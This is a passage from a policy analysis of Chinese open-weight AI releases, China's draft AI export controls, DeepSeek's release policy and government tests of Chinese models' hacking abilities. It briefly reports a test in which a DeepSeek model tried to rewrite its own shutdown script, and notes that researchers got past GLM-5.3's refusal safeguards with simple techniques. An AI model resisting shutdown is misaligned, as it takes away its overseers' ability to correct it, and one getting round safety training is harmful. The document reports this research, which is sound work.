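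Alibaba's choices suggest that small open models are worth more to it than an open flagship. It published small models throughout the year, even while it was closing the large ones. If opening Qwen3.8-Max had paid very well, Alibaba would probably have opened its successor too. But three months is a short trial, and agreements with large hosts can take longer to negotiate. With Qwen4-Max, the company competed on price instead. It charged 25 percent less for input than for Qwen3.8-Max, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

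If Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max mainly because Moonshot had opened K3, each Chinese developer would lose less under a rule restricting open releases by all of them than by holding back alone. Under such a rule, Alibaba would have had no open K3 to compete with. But Chinese developers would still face competition from open models made in other countries. OpenAI and Google both publish the weights of some smaller models, and the American startup Thinking Machines released an open model in the same week as K3.

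### Why a shortage of chips favours open weights

As Webster noted, startups short of chips struggle to serve their users while training their next models. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers within three days of launching K3. Publishing the weights lets companies elsewhere serve such customers on chips that US export controls bar Moonshot from buying. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that a developer that opens its weights can "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have invested in.

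More chips would reduce what Moonshot loses by keeping a model private. Suppose a customer spends $100 on K3. If an American cloud hosts the model and pays Moonshot 30 percent, Moonshot gets $30 and needs no chips. If Moonshot has spare chips and hosts the model itself, it gets $100 and pays for the computing, so it earns more as long as the computing costs less than $70. Without spare chips, Moonshot would give up the $30 and earn nothing by keeping the model private. If Moonshot had more chips, China might therefore ask for less in return for its restraint.

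Alibaba's record supports this reasoning. The company spent 50 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) on equipment and other investment in the third quarter, designs some of its own chips, and has usually kept its best models closed.

Other evidence weakens the link between chip shortages and open releases. Moonshot turned to open weights because its closed model had failed to attract users, and a company with plenty of chips can have that problem too. Meta had far more computing power than any Chinese startup when it published its Llama models in 2023. A shortage also doesn't always lead to openness. DoNews reported that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 plan because demand for GPT-6 Astra had strained its systems, but OpenAI didn't publish the model's weights. It was already famous and could expect its customers to wait.

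Alibaba also expects to be short of chips. Three days after the launch of Qwen4-Max, Wu told investors that new export controls had made supplies uncertain and that the company might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity. A cloud company with limited chips may prefer to keep its best model for the customers who pay most.

Some customers would not use a Chinese company's servers however many chips it had. Banks, hospitals and government offices often want to keep sensitive data on their own machines, and many foreign companies are reluctant to send it to China. Open weights let them use a Chinese model without sending their data there. Scientific American noted that the chip controls don't fully explain why Chinese developers publish their models, though Chan thinks limited compute makes publishing more attractive. More chips would probably make it easier for startups that already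 have a reputation to keep their models closed. They would make less difference to an unknown company that still needs to be noticed, or to DeepSeek, which doesn't charge the companies that host its models.

### How many people use the models

Chinese open models passed American ones in total Hugging Face downloads in August 2025, according to figures from the American Truly Open Models project that Luong cites. Later counts show the Qwen family still growing quickly.

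| Date | What was counted | Figure | Who counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2025 | Chinese models among the ten most downloaded large models on Hugging Face | 7 | Commission staff | Luong |
| End of 2025 | Models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face | Over 100,000 | Not stated | Luong |
| January 2026 | Qwen downloads from Hugging Face | Over 1 billion | Not stated | AI Central |
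| August 2026 | Qwen downloads from Hugging Face and ModelScope | Over 3 billion | Alibaba | eWeek |
| August 2026 | Models derived from Qwen | Over 300,000 | Alibaba | eWeek |

The August download figure, unlike January's, includes ModelScope, Alibaba's own site for sharing models, so the two figures don't show that use tripled in seven months. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a cloud company can download a model once and serve a million people. Counts of derived models have a similar problem. The commission staff's count included compressed copies and small add-ons as well as models retrained for a new purpose.

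Counts of the models themselves vary even more. The research group Epoch AI listed 622 American open models by the end of 2025 and 337 Chinese ones, up from 32 in 2022. The Chinese government claimed 1,509 Chinese models in July 2025. Luong notes that some trackers count every modified version as a separate model.

The most quoted figure for startups, that 80 percent of American ones build on Chinese models, is a rough estimate by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, not a survey result. An investor sees many young companies, but they are the ones seeking the firm's money, so they may not represent American startups as a whole. The evidence for individual companies is firmer. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service chatbot because it is cheap and performs about as well as the leading American models.

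The most downloaded model in the commission's 2025 ranking was a ByteDance model that captions videos, built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters. Much of China's lead in downloads comes from small models that would fall well below any threshold for dangerous abilities. China could stop publishing its strongest models and keep most of these downloads, at least at first. Over time it might lose some, because a well-known flagship model draws developers to smaller models in the same family.

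### The argument of "Two Loops"

Luong argues that open models strengthen China through two processes that reinforce each other. In the first, a company publishes a model, others improve or adapt it, and the next company starts from the improved version. DeepSeek, for example, trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to reason like R1 and claimed that the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini. This lets Chinese companies share development costs and save scarce computing power.

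The second process takes place in factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer adapts a small open model to inspect its products. Daily use of the model produces data that can't be collected from the internet, and developers use that data to build a better model, which more factories then adopt. China's unusually large manufacturing industry gives it many places to do this. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI and high-definition cameras reduced equipment repairs by 20 percent, saving a useful but modest sum of a little over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year.

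Inspecting products takes much less computing power than training a frontier model, so Luong thinks US export controls could miss the models that will matter most to industry. If Luong is right, trading open models for chips would be a bad deal for China. It would give up something that helps it manage without advanced chips, and the chips would do little for its factories.

The second process depends on data from factories, but a factory that downloads a model doesn't automatically send anything back to the developer. The factory owns its data and may want to keep it from competitors. Luong reports a related complaint from Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie, who wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was still "fragmented and scattered". Beijing has set up data platforms and accounting rules to encourage sharing, but this doesn't show that factory data is already improving models on a large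 scale.

The argument also gives little reason to publish the strongest models. Factories need small models, and Chinese developers could keep releasing those by distilling them from flagships they keep private. Withholding the flagships would harm the first process more, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba could no longer study and build on each other's best weights. Beijing could ask them to share the weights privately, but each additional copy would increase the risk of a leak.

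### The comparison with telecoms in Ethiopia

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, compares open models to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to developing countries. In 2006, ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network. Western lenders wanted Ethiopia to liberalise its economy, but the Chinese credit had no such condition. Within five years, mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold.

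Ethiopia awarded huge contracts without competitive bidding and then faced more than a decade of repayments. By the time it needed to expand the network, it depended so heavily on ZTE that it split the next contract between ZTE and another Chinese company, Huawei, to regain some bargaining power.

The chips, cloud services and trained engineers that support an AI model cost more than the model itself. Chinese companies would like to sell all of these together. When DeepSeek released a new model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware on the first day. Malaysia announced in 2025 that it would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips as its "sovereign" AI, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

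Sharma acknowledges that the comparison fails in one respect, because Ethiopia couldn't copy its base stations, while anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it forever and move it to other hardware. Adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days. A ministry could retrain on an American model within a few months. Projects in Southeast Asia combine Chinese and American models to avoid depending on either country.

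Sharma therefore argues that dependence comes from needing the next release. A government that has built its services on Qwen will want the next Qwen, because its current model will soon be out of date. This gives China little leverage at present, since other open models are available. That leverage would grow if local engineers, software and customised models all became tied to one Chinese model family.

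If Sharma is right, limiting releases would put this influence at risk. A country chooses a Chinese open model partly because it expects to control what it runs. If Beijing agreed with Washington to withhold the next version, that country would learn that its supply depended on their bargain. The agreement would also come only months after Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI. Some governments would move to other open models. The damage would be smaller if the limit covered only a few very capable models, since most ministries and small companies don't need those and couldn't run them.

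### What hosted access would preserve, and who would lose

If Chinese developers kept their strongest models private, they could still sell subscriptions and API access. The K3 launch suggests that a well-known company can attract many paying customers this way. Alibaba would also keep its cloud customers. Users abroad could try the models, and developers could build products on them, as they do with ChatGPT and Claude.

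The companies would lose customers who insist on running a model themselves, and customers they have too few chips to serve. They might keep some of the customers they can't serve by licensing the weights privately to a few large cloud companies. Moonshot already wants contracts with such companies, and few other users can run a model as large as K3. It could collect its 30 percent without putting the weights on the internet. But Moonshot most wants American clouds as hosts, and Washington could forbid them to sign. They might also be less willing to pay for a Chinese model if they could get DeepSeek's for free, so this plan works best if DeepSeek also withholds its weights.

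Private licensing would not help researchers who want to examine a model, or small companies that want to build on it without asking permission. Their work helped make Chinese models popular, and an unknown startup would find it harder to repeat Moonshot's rise.

The losses would fall unevenly within China. Moonshot has promised investors rapid growth and plans to list on the stock market, and it counts on other companies' chips to reach more customers. Z.ai also has shareholders to satisfy, and it sells AI services to governments that want control over their systems. DeepSeek charges no licence fees, so it would lose no income from them, but it would lose much of the worldwide reach that made it famous. Chinese chipmakers would have fewer well-known models to help them advertise their hardware abroad.

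Alibaba would lose the least from a limit on flagships and might gain. Companies that now run an open K3 or DeepSeek model in their own data centres would have to rent access instead, and Alibaba has more capacity than the startups do. But it has invested in Moonshot, so it would share some of that company's losses.

A supply of American chips wouldn't automatically compensate the companies that lost the most by limiting their open releases. Large cloud companies have the money and data centres to buy chips in bulk, but startups would bear much of the loss. Beijing would have to direct some of the chips, or cheap access to them, to Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek if it wanted them to support the bargain.

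## Is Beijing already limiting releases for its own reasons?

Beijing has done little so far to limit open releases. Since October 2026 it has required companies to register exports of China's most advanced AI technology, and it has proposed a licensing system that would cover the largest models. But under the draft, a company that publishes its weights would get a licence automatically. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot all kept publishing strong models through the summer and autumn. A promise to hold back such models would therefore go beyond China's current limits, though it would add less if Beijing came to see the models as a danger to China itself.

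### The Manus sale and the summer meetings

The magazine South Reviews (南风窗), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), argues that the attempted sale of the startup Manus did much to shape Chinese policy. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal, and in August Manus said it was independent again. Beijing's concern in this case was who would own the technology, not how criminals might use it.

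Reuters reported on 8 July that China's commerce ministry had spent the past month meeting leading technology companies to discuss possible limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced AI models, including some unreleased ones (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, attended. Two of the three unnamed sources said the talks covered both closed models and more open ones. One said officials had also discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. Officials had not settled the scope, and any limits might apply only to future models.

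According to two of the sources, the Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds software flaws, and about Washington using it against China. That is mainly a reason to build a Chinese equivalent, as Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, has publicly urged. But Beijing would also have more reason to keep such a model private than it had with any model Chinese companies had published before.

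Reuters could not learn how the limits would work, but it pointed to a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The participants proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would need a security review. Under the proposal, developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models at all, or could offer them only within China.

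Neither the ministries nor the companies answered Reuters' questions, but a later Chinese report broadly supports its story. Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account linked to state television, wrote in October that officials had started drafting new export rules in the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the technical limits for AI kept changing between drafts as the industry advanced, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

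### Xi's speech and the releases that followed

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, nine days after the Reuters report. Some observers took his call to "encourage open source and openness" as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster thinks they read too much into one line. One of the four views Xi presented on international AI development linked openness to innovation, but the next called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. He closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

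Companies kept publishing model weights over the following six weeks. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, and Alibaba released those of Qwen3.8-Max. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later. Alibaba and Z.ai had both attended the commerce ministry's meetings.

GLM-5.3 is the most informative of these releases because it came close to matching the Mythos abilities that worried Chinese officials. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the US government's AI testing centre found GLM-5.3 the best at cyber tasks of the open-weight models it evaluated, and about four months behind the US frontier. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 completed a working attack on a piece of software in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took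 full control of a program in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. Z.ai said the model's cyber skills had grown faster than it expected in the last stage of training.

Anthropic ran these tests in sealed environments, so they do not measure the harm an attacker could do to a defended network. Still, if Beijing had already decided to stop models near the level of Mythos, GLM-5.3 was an obvious candidate. Yet Z.ai published it after about as long a wait as is usual for Moonshot.

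### Which models Announcement No. 48 would cover

In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. They invited comments until 15 November. Twenty-three of the technologies are in AI, and the rest are in medicine and solar power. Companies would be barred from exporting the 14 technologies in the prohibited category and would need a licence to export the 26 in the restricted one.

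The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", which would need a licence. These are the two most sensitive grades in Chinese data law. The draft would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Technology for AI-assisted searching for software flaws would be restricted.

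An annex gives numerical limits for the core technology of large models. As South Reviews reports them, a model falls in the restricted category if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The compute condition is harder to meet than a model's total size suggests. Developers usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter in use per token of training data. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion at a time, so Alibaba would have needed about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. It trained Qwen3, its main model family of 2025, on 36 trillion. The mixture-of-experts models that Chinese developers favour will therefore usually meet the size condition before the compute condition.

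South Reviews compared the limits with existing models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but would still meet the limits because it ranks in the top ten. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so the limits would affect only models whose weights are unpublished. Of these four, only Ernie 5.0 would need a licence, because Baidu has kept its weights private.

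A top-ten ranking is an odd basis for a security rule, because a model can drop out of the top ten when competitors improve and still be as useful to an attacker as before. The condition makes more sense as a way to protect China's best technology from foreign competitors, who would have little interest in lower-ranked models.

### Why open release gets easier treatment than private licensing

The commerce ministry explained the draft in a set of questions and answers on the day of the announcement. It defines an export as the movement of restricted technology from China to another country. Hosted access does not count, because the model stays with its developer. Publishing weights does, since anyone abroad can then hold a copy, but the ministry promises to let these exports go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them.

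| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Runs a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |
| Publishes new weights openly | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export, which can get an automatic licence |
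| Installs the model on other companies' machines abroad | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the rules |

The result is strange if the aim is to prevent misuse. Suppose Alibaba wanted to license the private weights of Qwen4-Max to Microsoft for use in American data centres. Alibaba would need an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse. If Alibaba instead published the same weights online, where anyone, including Microsoft, could download them, it would qualify for an automatic licence. The draft would thus make it harder for Chinese companies to keep their weights private and still earn money from a few foreign hosts.

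The treatment is easier to understand as industrial policy. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the state newspaper Global Times that the catalogue helps prevent China's leading technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). A private sale to one foreign company, like the one Manus nearly completed, fits that description. An open release gives no single rival an advantage, and it brings Chinese developers the attention and users that Beijing wants for them.

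The ministry also cites security. The spokesperson said AI for generating malicious code could endanger "national security and the common security of mankind" if non-state actors or malicious groups obtained it. Bessent made a similar point in May about keeping models from non-state actors. The ministry also said China wants to work with other countries against the spread of dangerous AI technology and the loss of control over it.

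For the most dangerous models, how officials interpret the ban on malicious-code technology could matter more than the 2-trillion-parameter limit. Automatic licences make sense only for restricted technologies, because companies cannot get licences to export prohibited ones. A general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 can write attack code, but it writes far more ordinary software, so it does not clearly count as malicious-code technology. If officials decided that a later model did count, they could stop its release without a new rule.

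### Registration and the first two companies

The registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement, not after the consultation, and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

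On the form, the company gives its own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export. This suits a contract between two companies better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and often no price. The announcement does not list open release by name, but a licence that lets anyone use a model also lets foreigners use it.

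The ministry learns from registrations what companies are about to export. The announcement sets no test for registering, and companies decide for themselves whether the rules cover their technology. A company that underestimated its model's rank, or chose not to check it, could therefore publish the model without registering.

Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 22 October that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had already registered. English reports made this sound like permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quoted a translation stating that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese original states only that they had registered smoothly and then "completed" open-sourcing and licensing for use abroad. It does not describe an official weighing a model's risks and approving it.

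The claim has a single source, and neither company had replied to Reuters when Stan wrote. Yuyuan Tantian was trying to calm fears that China was about to close off its AI, so it had reason to choose two companies that had no trouble. If the account is accurate, a company can register and publish within a week, and the system now barely delays developers.

Catherine Thorbecke argued in a Straits Times opinion column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that Beijing was not shutting off the flow of models but was making clear that it could. Webster noted in August that the government could already use legal or other means to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. The new system would give officials a routine way to do so, with published limits, a list of the companies concerned, and a decision point before each release.

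### DeepSeek's rule for its own models

The strictest published Chinese rule on open releases is a company policy, DeepSeek's of 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the policy requires separate approvals for hosted access and open weights, so a model that DeepSeek considers safe enough for its own website does not automatically qualify for download.

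The two approvals might differ because someone who downloads a model gets it without the provider's filters. In a test published a week earlier, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 12 percent of trials with the filters on and 40 percent with them off.

DeepSeek gives each model a separate level in each of the policy's four risk areas:

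| Level | How the model compares in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or better than the strongest open model, but behind the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce risk, tests without filters, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or better than the leading closed models | Approval by the committee, and analysis showing a documented margin of safety |

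Using separate areas can identify models that an overall ranking would miss, such as one with average overall scores that is among the best in the world at planning cyberattacks. DeepSeek also separates its risk evaluation teams from the teams that manage releases, and its ethics committee must have at least seven members. The description published with each future model must list the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing.

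Judging by the US testing centre's results, GLM-5.3 would have been at L2 for cyberattacks if DeepSeek had built it. DeepSeek could still have published the weights once it had met the conditions and the committee had agreed. Its rule would delay the release of such a model and make someone responsible for the decision.

DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and the company does not promise to publish its full analysis of the strongest models. It can also change the policy at any time. The policy is therefore better evidence of how a leading Chinese developer thinks about release than of what DeepSeek will do under commercial pressure.

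An agreement with Washington could make DeepSeek's release policy stricter even if its text stayed the same. If Beijing kept the strongest models from Moonshot and Z.ai private, DeepSeek's threshold for routine release would stop rising, and more of its new models would have to go to the ethics committee.

### What might make Beijing stop a release

Webster asked Chinese and foreign experts why Beijing had allowed open releases to continue. He concludes that, in general, officials will intervene only if they see security risks that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits and that they cannot reduce by other means. He considers several events that could lead them to intervene.

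The most popular guess about why Beijing might limit releases is that open models could threaten Communist Party rule, but Webster finds this unlikely. Chinese internet users must verify their identity at several stages, and the platforms that reach many people are closely monitored. A dissident with a powerful model would still have to use those platforms to organise anyone. Running the best models also takes expensive hardware, and Chinese developers train some political restrictions into the weights.

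Cyberattacks on China are a more plausible trigger for limits. A Chinese open model could help criminals or hostile states attack Chinese systems, and if it caused a disaster elsewhere, other countries might blame China, as many did over Covid. But Webster points out that Chinese systems were already vulnerable, and that an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos came from experts using a strong model and enormous resources. Beijing would worry most about a group that has the skill, hardware and motive to attack China and lacks only a better model, but nobody knows whether such a group exists.

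A demonstration that a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, even one in a laboratory, could also change minds in Beijing. Officials could then tell developers to remove dangerous material from the training data, or to train models to refuse more reliably, and still let them publish. Webster thinks Beijing might consider such measures sufficient whether or not foreign experts agreed.

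Chinese officials may also believe they have time. If AI produces a new kind of danger, American companies will probably run into it first, because their models are ahead. Beijing could then stop its own companies before they publish anything similar. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Webster that a major incident could make Beijing halt the most advanced open releases and leave the others alone.

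Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights shortly after Webster wrote, and the release tests his account. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, had told Shen (2026) in July that China might reach the same view as the United States once its open models posed risks close to those of Mythos. Beijing had known about Mythos since April and had held meetings with Z.ai. After more than four months to prepare, it still allowed the release of a model that nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. This supports Webster's prediction that Beijing might act later than outsiders expect. It also suggests that a warning from America is not enough, and that officials may wait until a model causes actual damage.

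### How much a Chinese promise would add

The value of a Chinese promise to limit releases depends on what China would have done without it. The part of the restraint that would not have happened anyway is called additionality, a term also used for carbon offsets. An offset has no effect if a company pays a landowner to preserve a forest that the landowner never intended to cut down.

Suppose Chinese developers will finish ten models next year that Washington wants withheld. Even without a deal, they would keep three private for commercial reasons, and their own safety rules or Chinese officials would stop the release of another two. If Beijing promises to withhold all ten, the agreement changes what happens to only five. If the US based its concessions on stopping ten releases, it would give up twice as much as it thought for each release it prevented.

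Judging by 2026, a broad promise to limit open-weight releases would change quite a lot, mainly because it would cover the startups, which publish their leading models. Washington would gain little from a promise that covered only Alibaba's flagships, which the company now prefers to sell as a service.

An agreement would probably add less restraint as models become more dangerous, because Beijing has its own reasons to stop the release of a model that could cripple Chinese banks. Washington has little reason to offer concessions for restraint on weak models. An agreement would add most when a model worries the United States but the benefits of publishing it still outweigh the risks for China. GLM-5.3 seems to have been such a model.

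Neither side can observe what would have happened without an agreement, though China would know more about it than the United States. Beijing could insist that it had planned to allow every release, and American negotiators would find it hard to prove otherwise. The possibility of American concessions also gives Beijing a reason to postpone rules it might otherwise adopt, because replacing automatic licences with real reviews now would leave it with less to offer Washington later. No evidence shows that the ministries chose automatic licences for this reason, and their wish to support open-source development is enough to explain the choice. But the incentive to postpone stricter rules grows the longer Washington appears willing to make concessions.

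Washington could reasonably offer concessions for restraint that Beijing would have adopted on its own a year or two later, provided the concessions were small enough to reflect that the deal gains only that extra time. American negotiators could instead wait for China to act without offering it chips, but companies can publish dangerous models in the meantime, and nobody can recall those later.

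### Licences as something to trade

The licence system makes it easier for Beijing to carry out a promise to limit open releases. Without it, Beijing would have to negotiate with each company or issue a political order. Under the catalogue, the commerce ministry could end automatic licences for open releases above a stated limit and examine each application. The ministry has said it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops, so such a change would look like an ordinary revision.

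That would help Beijing avoid appearing to give in. Beijing describes the October draft as routine and says it targets no particular country. Chinese officials could describe a later rule against publishing certain models in the same terms and present it as a measure for China's own security, while American officials could call it a concession. An informal exchange of this kind would require less of both governments than a treaty.

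China has used export licences as a bargaining tool before. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths, then suspended them a few weeks later as part of a trade truce with the United States. American manufacturers need rare earths, so Washington bargains for China to grant export licences, whereas in a deal over open models it would bargain for China to refuse them. Tighter Chinese rules on open models would please American security officials even if Beijing got nothing in return, but they would hurt the American startups that build on Chinese models.

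Beijing's leverage would therefore come mostly from its ability to loosen the rules. It could review releases strictly while the United States allowed more chip exports, and return to automatic licences if Washington cut those exports again. This would give the United States a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain. But a model published during a breakdown would stay public even if the two sides later repaired the agreement. The threat to loosen also works only if China is willing to let its companies publish models it has treated as risky.

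China has also promised extra support under the new system for exports that serve cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, according to Xinhua. If Beijing agreed with Washington to withhold the strongest models, it would have to tell those members whether the limit applied to them too. Exempting them would give the weights to many foreign governments and companies, any of which could leak them, while including them would mean withholding technology from China's partners under a deal with the United States.

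## What would Washington gain if the releases stopped?

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest weights, criminals and terrorists would wait longer for dangerous abilities, American AI companies would face less competition, and Chinese AI might progress more slowly. The delay for criminals is the most valuable gain, though it would last only some months for each new ability. Less competition would help a few American companies but hurt their customers. Any slowdown in China would be small, and extra chips could easily cancel it.

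### How good the models are at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models for their governments. They published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The assessment relied mainly on two tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running its own code on the target machine. The best models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

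The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network and the model can set off alarms without penalty.

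The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal would have to get past those safeguards, so the scores exaggerate K3's disadvantage for criminal use. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Since its weights were not yet public, the testers presumably used a hosted version. If so, Moonshot would have had to screen requests better, as well as keep the weights private, to prevent misuse.

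GLM-5.3 overtook K3 a few weeks later. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

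Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but the joint assessment of K3 had found similar weaknesses in another Chinese model.

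The newest official result is more worrying for Washington. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Washington still reserves for approved American users. Anyone with enough hardware can now download a model that is roughly as capable at this kind of attack as the one the United States has tried to keep from foreigners.

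The British result suggests that Moonshot's curbs on the model's hacking skills, reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), left much of that ability in place. A model that plans well and writes good software can work out much of an attack without training on hacking. A deal that required developers to remove dangerous training data but still let them publish the weights could therefore achieve less than intended.

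### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually estimate the capability gap by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks and also tested it on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks, but only one released nearly seven months earlier on the networks. The institute trusts the short-task result more because it has more of those tasks.

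*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber scale, which combines results from many benchmarks. CAISI had put the same model about four months behind. The gap also varies by subject. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on hacking but one from December 2025 on overall ability.

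| Published | Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models since January, overall ability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
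| December 2026 | UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated network attacks | About 5 months, counted to the release of the weights |

Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier can vary by several months depending on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models, on purpose or by accident, to questions already on the internet. Public benchmarks may therefore understate the gap.

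These estimates give mixed evidence that Chinese models are catching up. The gap is narrower than the six to ten months the British institute measured through most of 2025, but in December the institute judged that it had "broadly held" since July. A model five months behind the frontier can now do more damage, though. In early 2026 such a model gave a skilled attacker modest help, and by November one could carry out long attacks on a simulated company network by itself.

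### What six or twelve months would buy

If Moonshot had held back K3.1 Pro's weights for six months, they would have come out in May 2027, eleven months after Mythos 5 instead of five. A twelve-month delay would have made the gap seventeen months.

Defenders would use the time to find flaws, write patches and install them. They can now find flaws quickly. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

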